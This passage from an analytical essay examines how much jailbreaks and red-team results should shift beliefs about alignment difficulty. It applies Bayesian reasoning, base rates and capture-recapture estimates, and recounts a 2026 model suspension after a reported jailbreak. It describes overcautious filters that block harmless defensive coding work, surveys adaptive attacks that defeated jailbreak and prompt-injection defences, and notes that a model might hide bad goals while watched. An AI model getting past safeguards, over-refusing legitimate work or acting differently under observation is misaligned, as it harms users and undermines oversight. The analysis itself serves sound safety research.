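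An optimist can take this as good news, since money and effort improve resistance to jailbreaks, and many easy breaks must then reflect a lack of both. A pessimist can point out that the effort has made systems take longer to break but has never produced one that the institute could not break. Both are right about the data. Companies have shown that enough effort can slow attacks, but nobody has shown that any amount can make universal jailbreaks impossible.

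Outsiders can rarely measure W because companies don't publish how many people work on each safeguard or what it costs, though they sometimes release partial information. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. That is enough to call the effort serious, but not enough to calculate W.

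A repair puts an upper limit on how much work a fault required, which a failure alone cannot do. If a developer has already done work W and fixes a fault with extra work w, then the work D required for that fault was at most W + w. This limit applies only to that fault, so a developer can fix a hundred jailbreaks quickly and still not know how to prevent the next one. Critics who compare such repairs to patching a dam are making a claim about the whole class of faults. To support it, they need evidence that people keep finding new jailbreaks with similar effort after each repair, and a list of jailbreaks doesn't show this.

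### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The events of June 2026 show how much people can read into one demonstration. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, and also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a government order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationalities in real time. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, reports running a script that queried Fable 5 once a minute and losing access at 9:59 that evening.

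The government said it acted for national security reasons. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models, bypassing their safeguards against misuse. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. If officials believed the method might expose the full abilities of a model this good at hacking, they had a reason to act before a complete analysis.

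Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. By the end of the month, it had added that in one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

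Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped to create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting software flaws, read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, since people who defend networks find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. A script that tests such a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, so Moussouris's test and Anthropic's demonstration of an exploit may be the same code.

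Moussouris is a well-qualified witness, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. Their view of the policy deserves weight, but if she was right, they had not read the paper, so their letter adds little evidence about the jailbreak itself.

The order isn't clear evidence of danger either. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, doubted that objective security concerns were behind the decision and cited the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source close to the administration's thinking suggested that resolving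 the dispute might depend on a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

The sources also give different accounts of what British testers had found. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and Quartz (2026) reported this as covering the UK AI Security Institute. Yet CNAS, citing Anthropic's own model card, describes a jailbreak by the institute that reached long agent tasks within days. The two accounts are compatible if that jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, or was still unfinished. But Anthropic's statement suggests that the safeguards had held, whereas CNAS's account suggests that specialists were well on the way to getting past them.

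On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to everyone the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, but that sense of the word has little to do with whether a model pursues what its developers intend. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

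Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The controls were lifted 18 days after the order, so the extra work to block this one technique was small for a company of Anthropic's size. However, the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests.

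Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. The repair partly supports this. Blocking the technique was easy, but a filter that sees only the conversation may be unable to block it without also affecting defenders. Anthropic makes a similar point about hacking tasks that security professionals also perform, where legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. More training cannot give a model that information. The problem is therefore hard partly because the model lacks facts about the user, and a perfectly aligned model would lack them too. After access returned, Moussouris continued to criticise "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

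Amazon's finding only weakly supports the argument from jailbreaks, even though a lot of effort went into the safeguards. It showed at most that some input could get past them. Anthropic says it blocked the output only as a precaution, as part of a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. It had made this margin larger than for any earlier model, which gave testers more harmless behaviour to unlock and report as a jailbreak. The British result is better evidence because those testers attacked the well-defended core and made progress within days.

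### Grading danger

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each step several times more serious than the one before. Assessors add up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, its capability gain is zero, and assessors stop scoring and rate it 0. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably have been rated 0. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result when it drafted the scale, but it is reasonable to judge a tool's danger by comparing it with what attackers already have.

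Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that the severity of a jailbreak is not a measure of difficulty. A jailbreak that would have been serious in 2021 rates 0 now that scanners catch the flaw. The model behaves identically in both cases, and its developer would face the same task in preventing the behaviour, so only the baseline has changed. If severity measured difficulty, alignment would have become easier because other companies improved their scanners.

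CNAS proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task, and unlocks are the dangerous things it makes available. This scheme might have rated the British jailbreak above Amazon's because the British one worked in agent tasks. Both schemes grade danger and consider the attacker's effort in finding or reproducing a technique, but neither has an axis for the developer's effort in removing the fault.

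Anthropic's rating scheme considers repair at only one point. Assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating, but never lower it, and one reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch. Even then, slow repair presumably counts because it gives attackers more time. A flaw that took years to fix but gave attackers nothing new would still rate 0.

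## How far a successful attack should change a belief

Suppose someone undecided about whether alignment is hard learns that testers have broken another model. The break shows that the developer's work fell short, but not by how much, so it can't settle the question. It can still justify more confidence that alignment is hard, and probability theory has a rule for calculating how much more.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

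In this section, "hard" means that aligning advanced systems would take more work than people are likely to do in time, and "tractable" means that it would not. The odds are the probability of "hard" divided by the probability of "tractable". Someone who thinks each is 50% likely has odds of 1 to 1, and someone who is 75% confident that alignment is hard has odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

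The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if alignment is hard, divided by its probability if alignment is tractable. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that alignment is hard, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Odds of *x* to 1 correspond to a probability of *x*/(*x* + 1).

The discovery of some jailbreak for a leading model should only slightly strengthen the belief that alignment is hard. I have made up the following probabilities to show the method. If alignment is hard, somebody was almost certain to find a jailbreak, so I assign that a probability of 0.99. It was also very likely if alignment is tractable, because developers may not have finished the work and many people were looking for jailbreaks, so I assign 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a 50% belief that alignment is hard to about 51%.

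If nobody had found a jailbreak, the probabilities would have been 0.01 and 0.05, a ratio of 0.2, and the belief would have fallen from 50% to about 17%.

When testers would probably have found a flaw if it existed, their failure to find it is evidence that it isn't there, though rarely proof. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of ways to test AI systems, rightly warns that a system isn't necessarily safe just because testers found no flaws, but it exaggerates when it adds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

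### Both outcomes have to count

Before anyone looked, the chance that somebody would find a jailbreak was 97%, the average of 0.99 and 0.95. So the person had a 97% chance of ending up at 51% and a 3% chance of ending up at 17%. Weighted by those chances, the two results average exactly 50%, the belief the person started with.

This holds for any choice of numbers. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the principle as a balance, in which a high probability of weak evidence in one direction offsets a low probability of strong evidence in the other. If you knew that tomorrow's test would make you more confident regardless of the result, you should already be more confident today.

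Anyone who counts a successful attack as evidence that alignment is hard must count a failed attack as evidence that it is not. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses a priest's 1631 account of witch trials to illustrate the mistake of counting opposite outcomes as evidence for the same belief. In those trials, an evil life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. A pessimist makes the same mistake by treating every broken model as a sign that alignment is hard and every unbroken one as a sign that the model is hiding something. An optimist can also make it, by taking a break as proof that testing works and the lack of one as proof that the model is safe.

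The two changes in belief need not be the same size, however. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* treats the continued success of simple tricks, after years of patching, as real evidence that alignment is not easy. A footnote adds that if developers did finally solve jailbreaks, this would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because succeeding after many years of trial and error is different from succeeding easily. These two positions can be consistent because there was a third possibility, that simple attacks would never have worked at all. Some more invented numbers illustrate this.

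| Outcome | Probability if hard | Probability if tractable | Belief in "hard", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attacks never work | 0.02 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Developers stop cheap attacks after years of work | 0.38 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Cheap attacks still work after years of work | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |

Late success lowers the belief by 11 points, while continued failure raises it by 25. But users broke ChatGPT within days of its release in 2022, which ruled out the top row. With these numbers, that discovery alone should have raised the belief from 50% to 55%. For someone who has already made that adjustment, late success would lower the belief by 16 points and continued failure would raise it by 20. Solving jailbreaks would then be nearly as informative as failing to solve them, so the footnote probably understates how strong the evidence from solving them would be.

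### Why the ease of an attack can matter

The result in the bottom row of the table is much stronger evidence that alignment is hard than the existence of a jailbreak alone. Suppose testers use a public method to break a model in minutes, after its developer has worked on defences for years. If the probability of this result is 0.6 when alignment is hard and 0.2 when it is tractable, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a 50% belief that alignment is hard rises to 75%.

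The existence of a jailbreak is weak evidence that alignment is hard, because almost any complicated system fails on some input, whether or not its problems are tractable. The time an attack takes is more informative because it could easily have been different. If the problem were tractable, years of work would probably have stopped at least the publicly known methods. The 0.2 accounts for the possibility that the developer worked on other things or left a gap open to avoid blocking legitimate users.

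If testers had taken longer or had to invent a method, the probabilities would have been 0.4 and 0.8, and the belief would have fallen to 33%. So someone who was alarmed when UK AISI broke a model in 10 minutes should have been somewhat reassured when a model released six months later took more than seven hours to break.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about tests of a single model. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a test succeeds against unsafe models than against safe ones. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a break multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it breaks 90% of both, a break leaves the odds unchanged. Kaur recommends measuring the rate for unsafe models by running the test on a model known to be unsafe. Companies often build such models, but almost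 none publish the result.

Nobody can run that check on the question of whether alignment is hard. There is no second world, known to be one where alignment is tractable, in which to count how often testers break models within minutes. The inputs are judgements, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Probability of the evidence if hard / if tractable | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
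|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.95 | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.6 / 0.2 | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| 0.8 / 0.1 | 47% | 89% | 99% |

Someone who thinks that companies have made only a moderate effort to stop jailbreaks might raise the 0.2 to 0.4, because limited effort makes quick breaks more likely even if the problem is tractable. The same break would then move that person from 50% to only 60%. This is one reason people who agree about every test result can disagree about what the results imply. They may make more progress by arguing about how hard companies have tried than by exchanging more examples of jailbreaks.

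### Compared with what?

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so a successful attack can strongly favour one over the other without making either likely. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) discusses the example of seeing one white swan. This refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio between "90% of swans are white" and "all swans are black" is infinite. But the sighting gives little reason to believe the 90% figure, since the true share could be 30% or 99%.

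"Tractable" likewise covers several possibilities. One is alignment by default, where models pick up acceptable values without special difficulty. Another is that alignment takes a lot of ordinary engineering, which companies have begun but not finished. A quick successful attack after years of effort is surprising under the first possibility but much less so under the second.

Suppose that someone assigns 30% to "hard", 20% to alignment by default and 50% to unfinished engineering, and puts the probability of the break under these views at 0.6, 0.05 and 0.4 respectively. After the break, "hard" rises to 46%, alignment by default falls to 3% and unfinished engineering barely changes, at 51%. The break favours "hard" over alignment by default by 12 to 1, but "tractable", which combines the other two views, falls only from 70% to 54% and is still more likely than "hard". A pessimist who argues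 only against alignment by default can therefore be right about that without having shown that alignment is hard.

### The fishing net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone who casts a net into a pond and catches only large fish, because the holes in the net are too big to hold small ones. *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen, 2012) explains the usual lesson, drawn by the philosopher Elliott Sober among others, that both probabilities in the ratio should take into account how the observer collected the evidence. With that net, any fish caught is certain to be large whatever else is in the pond, so the ratio is 1 and the catch is no evidence that most of the pond's fish are large.

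Kotzen thinks this lesson needs revising, partly because it is unclear how much the description of how the evidence was obtained should include. If the description of the fishing trip includes the fact that it produced a large fish, the catch is certain on every hypothesis, and by the same reasoning no observation could ever be evidence for anything. For a red team, a sensible description would include the team's skill, tools, access and hours, but not whether it succeeded.

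Red teams look for failures, and users post the rare outrageous answer rather than the many dull ones. If a team has unlimited time and keeps going until it breaks the model, its method guarantees a break. How long the break took is still informative, because the method did not fix that in advance. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* treats such effects as a matter of degree, because changing how people observe changes how well the possible observations distinguish between the hypotheses. Finding a break therefore becomes gradually less informative as the search gets longer.

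The chance of finding at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt finds one. If *p* is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the chance of finding at least one is about 1% after 1,000 attempts and about 86% after 198,000, the number of attempts in the test described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Suppose that weak safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts and strong ones once in 100,000. The chance of finding at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 9.5% with weak safeguards and 1% with strong ones, so finding one raises a 50% belief that the safeguards are weak to about 91%. In 198,000 attempts, the chance is nearly 100% with weak safeguards and 86% with strong ones, so finding a failure raises the same 50% belief to only 54%.

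Counting the failures recovers much of the information lost in a longer search, since 198,000 attempts should produce about 20 failures with weak safeguards and two with strong ones. A small count can even be evidence that a model is safer. Kaur gives the example of using 520 harmful prompts to test whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. Exactly one failure lowers a 50% belief in the higher rate to about 13%, because a model with that rate would typically fail about five times. Headlines about testers breaking a model rarely give the number of attempts, so readers usually can't tell whether to be more or less worried.

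People also select which breaks to talk about. The ratio of 3 for a quick break assumes that the observer chose the model before seeing the result. If five companies' models are tested independently and only the worst result becomes famous, the chance of at least one quick break is 99% if alignment is hard and 67% if it is tractable. The ratio then falls to about 1.5, and the belief rises to 60% instead of 75%. With twenty models, it would hardly rise. UK AISI has found large gaps between companies, and between subjects on the same model, so people can easily pick an example that supports their view.

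### When testers find nothing

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. This "rule of three" follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If the complication has probability *p* in each operation, the chance of seeing none in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* times *n* is about 3. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without the complication can rule out a rate much above 1%, but can't rule out a rate of half a percent.

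For AI models, 520 clean answers give an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174, and 198,000 would give one in 66,000. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Even at one failure in 66,000, a billion queries of the tested kind would produce about 15,000 failures. Most real queries are not attacks, so the actual number should be far lower, but a test with no failures can't show that it is zero.

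Clean results are also weaker evidence about rarer failures. Suppose Kaur thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts should lower Kaur's belief in the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%, because most such runs would be clean at either rate. A tester needs about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with the usual 95% confidence.

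These calculations assume independent attempts, but a good attacker learns from each refusal. Kaur therefore counts an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, as having run one trial instead of a hundred. A second trial requires someone to start without knowing what the first expert learned. By this count, the upper limit on the next team's chance of success is 26% after ten separate teams have failed, and 95% after only one has.

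Anthropic's testing shows how misleading the larger count can be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version of the company's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three would put the rate below about one in 190,000. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The limit applied at best to attempts like those the participants had made, and the experts' attempts were of a different kind.

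Progress that carries over between attempts also matters when an attack has several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a clean record limits the risk from such a campaign only when combined with a model of what the attacker loses with each failure. If an attack has ten stages and each succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who must start over after every failure has a one in ten billion chance of getting through in a single run. One who can resume from the last completed stage needs about 100 tries across all the stages. A tester who had watched a few thousand complete runs fail might think both attackers were harmless.

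Even when attackers don't adapt, some queries are much more dangerous than others. Jones and colleagues sent the same queries to models repeatedly and found that some queries the models usually refused occasionally produced useful instructions. If query *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one query succeeds is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ), and the few worst queries often account for most of it. Jones and colleagues used the worst queries in a small test to predict the worst in a larger one. They forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a test of 900, and were within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse cases. A developer can therefore learn something about failures that haven't happened yet, but the method doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics.

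### Severe tests

Mayo would object to basing the argument on likelihood ratios at all. For Mayo, data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Mayo treats severity as a measure of how well the claim has been tested, not as the probability that it is true.

Finding a jailbreak is a very weak test of the claim that alignment is hard. With the invented numbers, if alignment were tractable, there was only a 5% chance that the search would find none and so count against the claim. Checking whether a public method still works within minutes is a better test, because if alignment were tractable, there was an 80% chance that it would not. The same standard applies to the optimists' claim that a set of safeguards is strong. That claim passes a severe test if a skilled team with good tools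 spends weeks trying to break the safeguards and fails, but not if a few volunteers give up after an afternoon.

Mayo objects to likelihood ratios mainly because they depend only on the observed data and ignore how a researcher chose the hypothesis or the data. The description "in minutes, by a public method, after years of effort" is open to this objection. Somebody who wanted to show that alignment is hard could look through hundreds of tests, pick the worst and describe it by whichever details made it look worst. The ratio would still be 3, just as if they had named the model and the time limit in advance. People who use Bayes' rule can answer that the selection is part of the evidence and belongs in both probabilities, as in the example of the five companies. But they then need to know how the attack was selected, and people who post jailbreaks seldom explain this. A red team could satisfy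 both sides by publishing its targets and time limits before it starts and then reporting every result.

### Everything else that people know

In philosophy, the requirement of total evidence is the rule that one should use all the relevant evidence. Kotzen illustrates it with a snake slithering towards someone. "A snake is coming" is a reason to fear death, but someone who knows that it is a corn snake, which is harmless to people, should not reason from the vaguer description. "Testers broke the model" can likewise be too vague to reason from when details of the attack are available.

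The total evidence also includes the enormous number of ordinary requests that models handle well. This record is evidence against alignment being hard only for people who think the difficulty would have shown up in ordinary use by now. Suppose the record has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is tractable and 0.6 if it is hard. Someone who was 75% confident that alignment is hard after the quick break should then drop to 67%. An optimist might put the second probability at 0.3 and drop to 50%. A pessimist might put it at 0.9 too, because a capable system with the wrong goals would also have reasons to behave well while people were watching, and would stay at 75%.

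Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, and a billion good answers are not independent. Once a model has answered a million cooking questions properly, the next million good answers are close to certain whether or not alignment is hard, so they add little evidence. Jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness overlap in the same way, so the twentieth adds far less than the first.

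Testing a model on attacks also can't replace testing it on ordinary requests, or vice versa. A model could resist every known attack and still give bad advice in response to an innocent question. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the test prompts differ from everyday queries, but not how closely they resemble real attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use.

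## The base rate of known attacks

Bayes' rule requires starting odds, which people often take from a base rate, or how often something happens in a stated class of cases. Someone who says that AI safeguards always fail may mean any of three rates: the share of tested models that somebody has broken, the share of proposed defences that later failed, or the share of real requests that end in harmful output. Testers have broken nearly every model they seriously attacked, and experts have defeated most of the defences they chose to re-examine. The third rate is not public and could be tiny.

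### Broken models

The UK AI Security Institute has broken every model it has tested. These were leading models, and a skilled team attacked them, sometimes with the developer's help. The 100% rate is evidence of what such a team can eventually do to models built with current methods, but not of how often ordinary users succeed.

Goel and colleagues tested weaker, publicly known attacks on 39 open-weight models, and all 39 gave a smaller share of acceptable answers under attack. Twenty-nine dropped one grade on a five-grade scale, and six dropped two. Among five models that also accept images, one did better under attack.

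When testers break almost every model, one more break hardly helps to compare developers, because even careful developers' models break. A weaker test can be more useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe a search that combined only simple, public techniques. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. This separated the models, whereas a determined expert might have broken all four.

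The uniform record is still evidence about the whole class of models. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that experts can break every model of the current kind, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all lower break rates. If experts can break every model, *n* breaks in *n* tests are certain. Under the alternative, the probability of that result is 1/(*n* + 1). Thirty breaks in a row would raise the 10% belief to about 77.5%, but a thirty-first would raise it to only about 78%, so a new report of a broken model adds little to the evidence already in the record.

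The models in the record have a lot in common, so thirty breaks are weaker evidence than thirty independent tests would be. The record doesn't identify the cause, which could be the training method, the companies' haste or the number of attackers. Large conventional programs have a similar record. *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's 2026 post about its Firefox browser, says the industry had long thought it unrealistic to bring exploits down to zero and had tried to make them expensive instead. A break rate near 100% is therefore normal for complicated software, including the browsers people use for banking.

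### Broken defences

The track record of defences starts with image recognition. Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a program mislabels them. Other researchers then try to defeat them with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works.

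According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attacks defeated ten of ten detection methods in an early test, and later seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then bypassed thirteen of thirteen in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the inventors of those defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight of eight defences for language models in 2025, each more than half the time.

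In the latest large re-evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models and found that none was robust. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team picked the twelve to cover a range of approaches, so they aren't a random sample. Only two were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to turn the model against its own user. The team also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how hard they were to break.

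Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a forecast. If attackers have broken *s* of *n* defences, the probability that they will break the next one is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that every break rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first test. In effect, it adds one imaginary broken defence and one imaginary surviving defence to the record, so a short run of breaks doesn't produce a forecast of 100%.

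| Defences tested | Broken | Forecast for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Early detectors of altered images | 10 of 10 | 92% |
| Image defences from a 2018 conference | 7 of 9 | 73% |
| Image defences, 2020 | 13 of 13 | 93% |
| Prompt-injection defences, 2025 | 8 of 8 | 90% |
| Language-model defences, October 2025 | 12 of 12 | 93% |

After a perfect record of twelve breaks, the forecast that the next defence will be broken is 93%, but the outcome for the next twelve is much less certain. Under the same assumption, the chance that attackers will break all of the next twelve is 13/25, or 52%, which leaves a 48% chance that at least one survives.

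These forecasts also apply only to the kind of defence that experts choose to attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 211 image defences with public code. They count just over thirty published defences that later work has broken, or roughly one for every seven on their list. That is a minimum for the break rate, since nobody has published an attack on most of the others. Researchers don't regard breaking a single defence as much of a contribution, so they tend to publish breaks in batches. Many defences are also hard to attack because their code is hard to run. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each of the 211 papers and got the code from only 46 to work. The true share of breakable defences could be anywhere between about one in seven and nearly all of them, though the results of the batches suggest the high end.

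### Whether the next defence belongs to the same class

Laplace's rule treats the next defence as another draw from the same pool, but a new defence may work differently from the earlier ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine set-ups against an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A forecast for this defence based on the record of the other set-ups would have been badly wrong.

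That success may not extend to jailbreaks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets that the testers had planted, so the testers knew what a leak would contain. Ordinary code can look for a known password, but it can't recognise every way of explaining how to make a weapon. Developers use trained filters for that, which belong to the class of defences with the bad record. Nasr and colleagues attacked four of these filters, and even the most resistant failed 71% of the time.

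Some image defences have survived too. One is a form of adversarial training that keeps generating new attacks, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as still robust in tests. However, it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on normal images. Other defences have been mathematically proven to work, but usually only against changes even smaller than those already invisible to people. Lasting defences are therefore possible, but those built so far have major drawbacks or a narrow purpose.

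Companies also combine defences, while most re-evaluations attack them one at a time. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two comparisons, one of 19 attacks against nine defences and one of nine against nine, neither of which found a single best defence. CASCADE itself tests combinations, which earlier studies had not done systematically. A combination might deserve a more optimistic forecast than its parts, but Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they stacked several filters, and the UK institute's perfect record includes companies' layered systems.

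Novelty alone is not a good reason to expect a defence to survive. Developers have only begun to consider defences that group related queries to catch an attacker who keeps adjusting a failed request. In November 2026, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* showed how attackers could get past them. The researchers attacked their own version of the defence rather than a deployed one, so a company might still build a better version. But anyone who proposes a new defence should be able to say which feature of the broken defences theirs lacks.

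### Harmful output in real use

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of real requests that lead to harmful output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say confidentiality agreements hide the true extent of misuse risks from policymakers and the public.

Test results alone can't show how often real use ends in harmful output. In the test by Goel and colleagues, the 39 models answered about 80% of hazardous prompts acceptably, and about 60% once the testers added attacks. The failure rate under attack was therefore about 40%, but every prompt in the test had been written to be dangerous. Converting this into a rate for real use requires knowing what share of real requests are like that, and this unknown share matters far more here than the measured failure rate. If the share is one in 10,000, about one real request in 25,000 ends in harmful output, but if it is one in ten million,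 the figure is about one in 25 million.

A good estimate would help governments judge how much harm misuse does. It would also be evidence about average-case reliability, but only weak evidence about how hard a model is to break.

### Why known attacks are a poor guide

The number of published jailbreaks depends on which ones people look for, choose to report and are allowed to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, which encourages people to look for them. But participants sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's forbids them to disclose even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. A bounty can therefore help a company learn of more jailbreaks while fewer become public.

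The rules for disclosing jailbreaks also differ by subject. Since the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has let anyone report a cyber jailbreak of that model without a confidentiality agreement, and publish it after agreeing with Anthropic on the timing. If published cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 come to outnumber biological ones, the difference in rules could fully explain the gap.

Companies may not act on some reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Researchers also withhold details. Goel and colleagues won't name even the papers their attacks came from, to protect users and the integrity of the test. This is sensible,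 but outsiders then can't tell whether two reports describe the same attack.

Even if every attack were disclosed, it wouldn't be obvious what to count as one jailbreak. Ten simple techniques can be combined in 1,023 ways, so someone who counts every working combination could report hundreds of jailbreaks instead of ten.

Models also do better on old tests as companies patch known jailbreaks and train on them, whether or not new attacks have become harder to find. Nasr and colleagues examined one defence that let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection but 96% of the attacks they adapted to that defence. They found that defences with near-perfect scores on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

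### Estimating undiscovered flaws

Biologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then catch a second group and count the tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the logic of this method, called capture-recapture, and mentions its use for software faults. The share of the second catch with tags should be about the same as the share of the whole population caught the first time. If the first catch has *n*₁ animals, the second has *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated population is

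*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one red team finds 40 jailbreaks in a model, a second team working separately finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%, so it probably found about 40% of all the jailbreaks, which makes the total about 100. The teams have found 58 different jailbreaks between them, leaving about 42 undiscovered. If only three were on both lists, the estimated total would be 400.

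The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, and it can greatly underestimate the total when they aren't. Suppose a model has 20 obvious jailbreaks that every team finds, and 1,000 obscure ones that each have a 1% chance of being found by any given team. Two teams would typically find 30 each, with about 20 in common. The formula would then give a total of 45, when the real total is 1,020. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) notes an argument that no unbiased estimate is possible in such cases without already knowing how much the chances of discovery vary.

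The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which discusses the method's use in checking software, points out that this happens if an item on one list is less likely to be on the other, or if the lists contain false entries. Two red teams that divided the work would cause the first problem, and reports of jailbreaks that yield only nonsense might cause the second.

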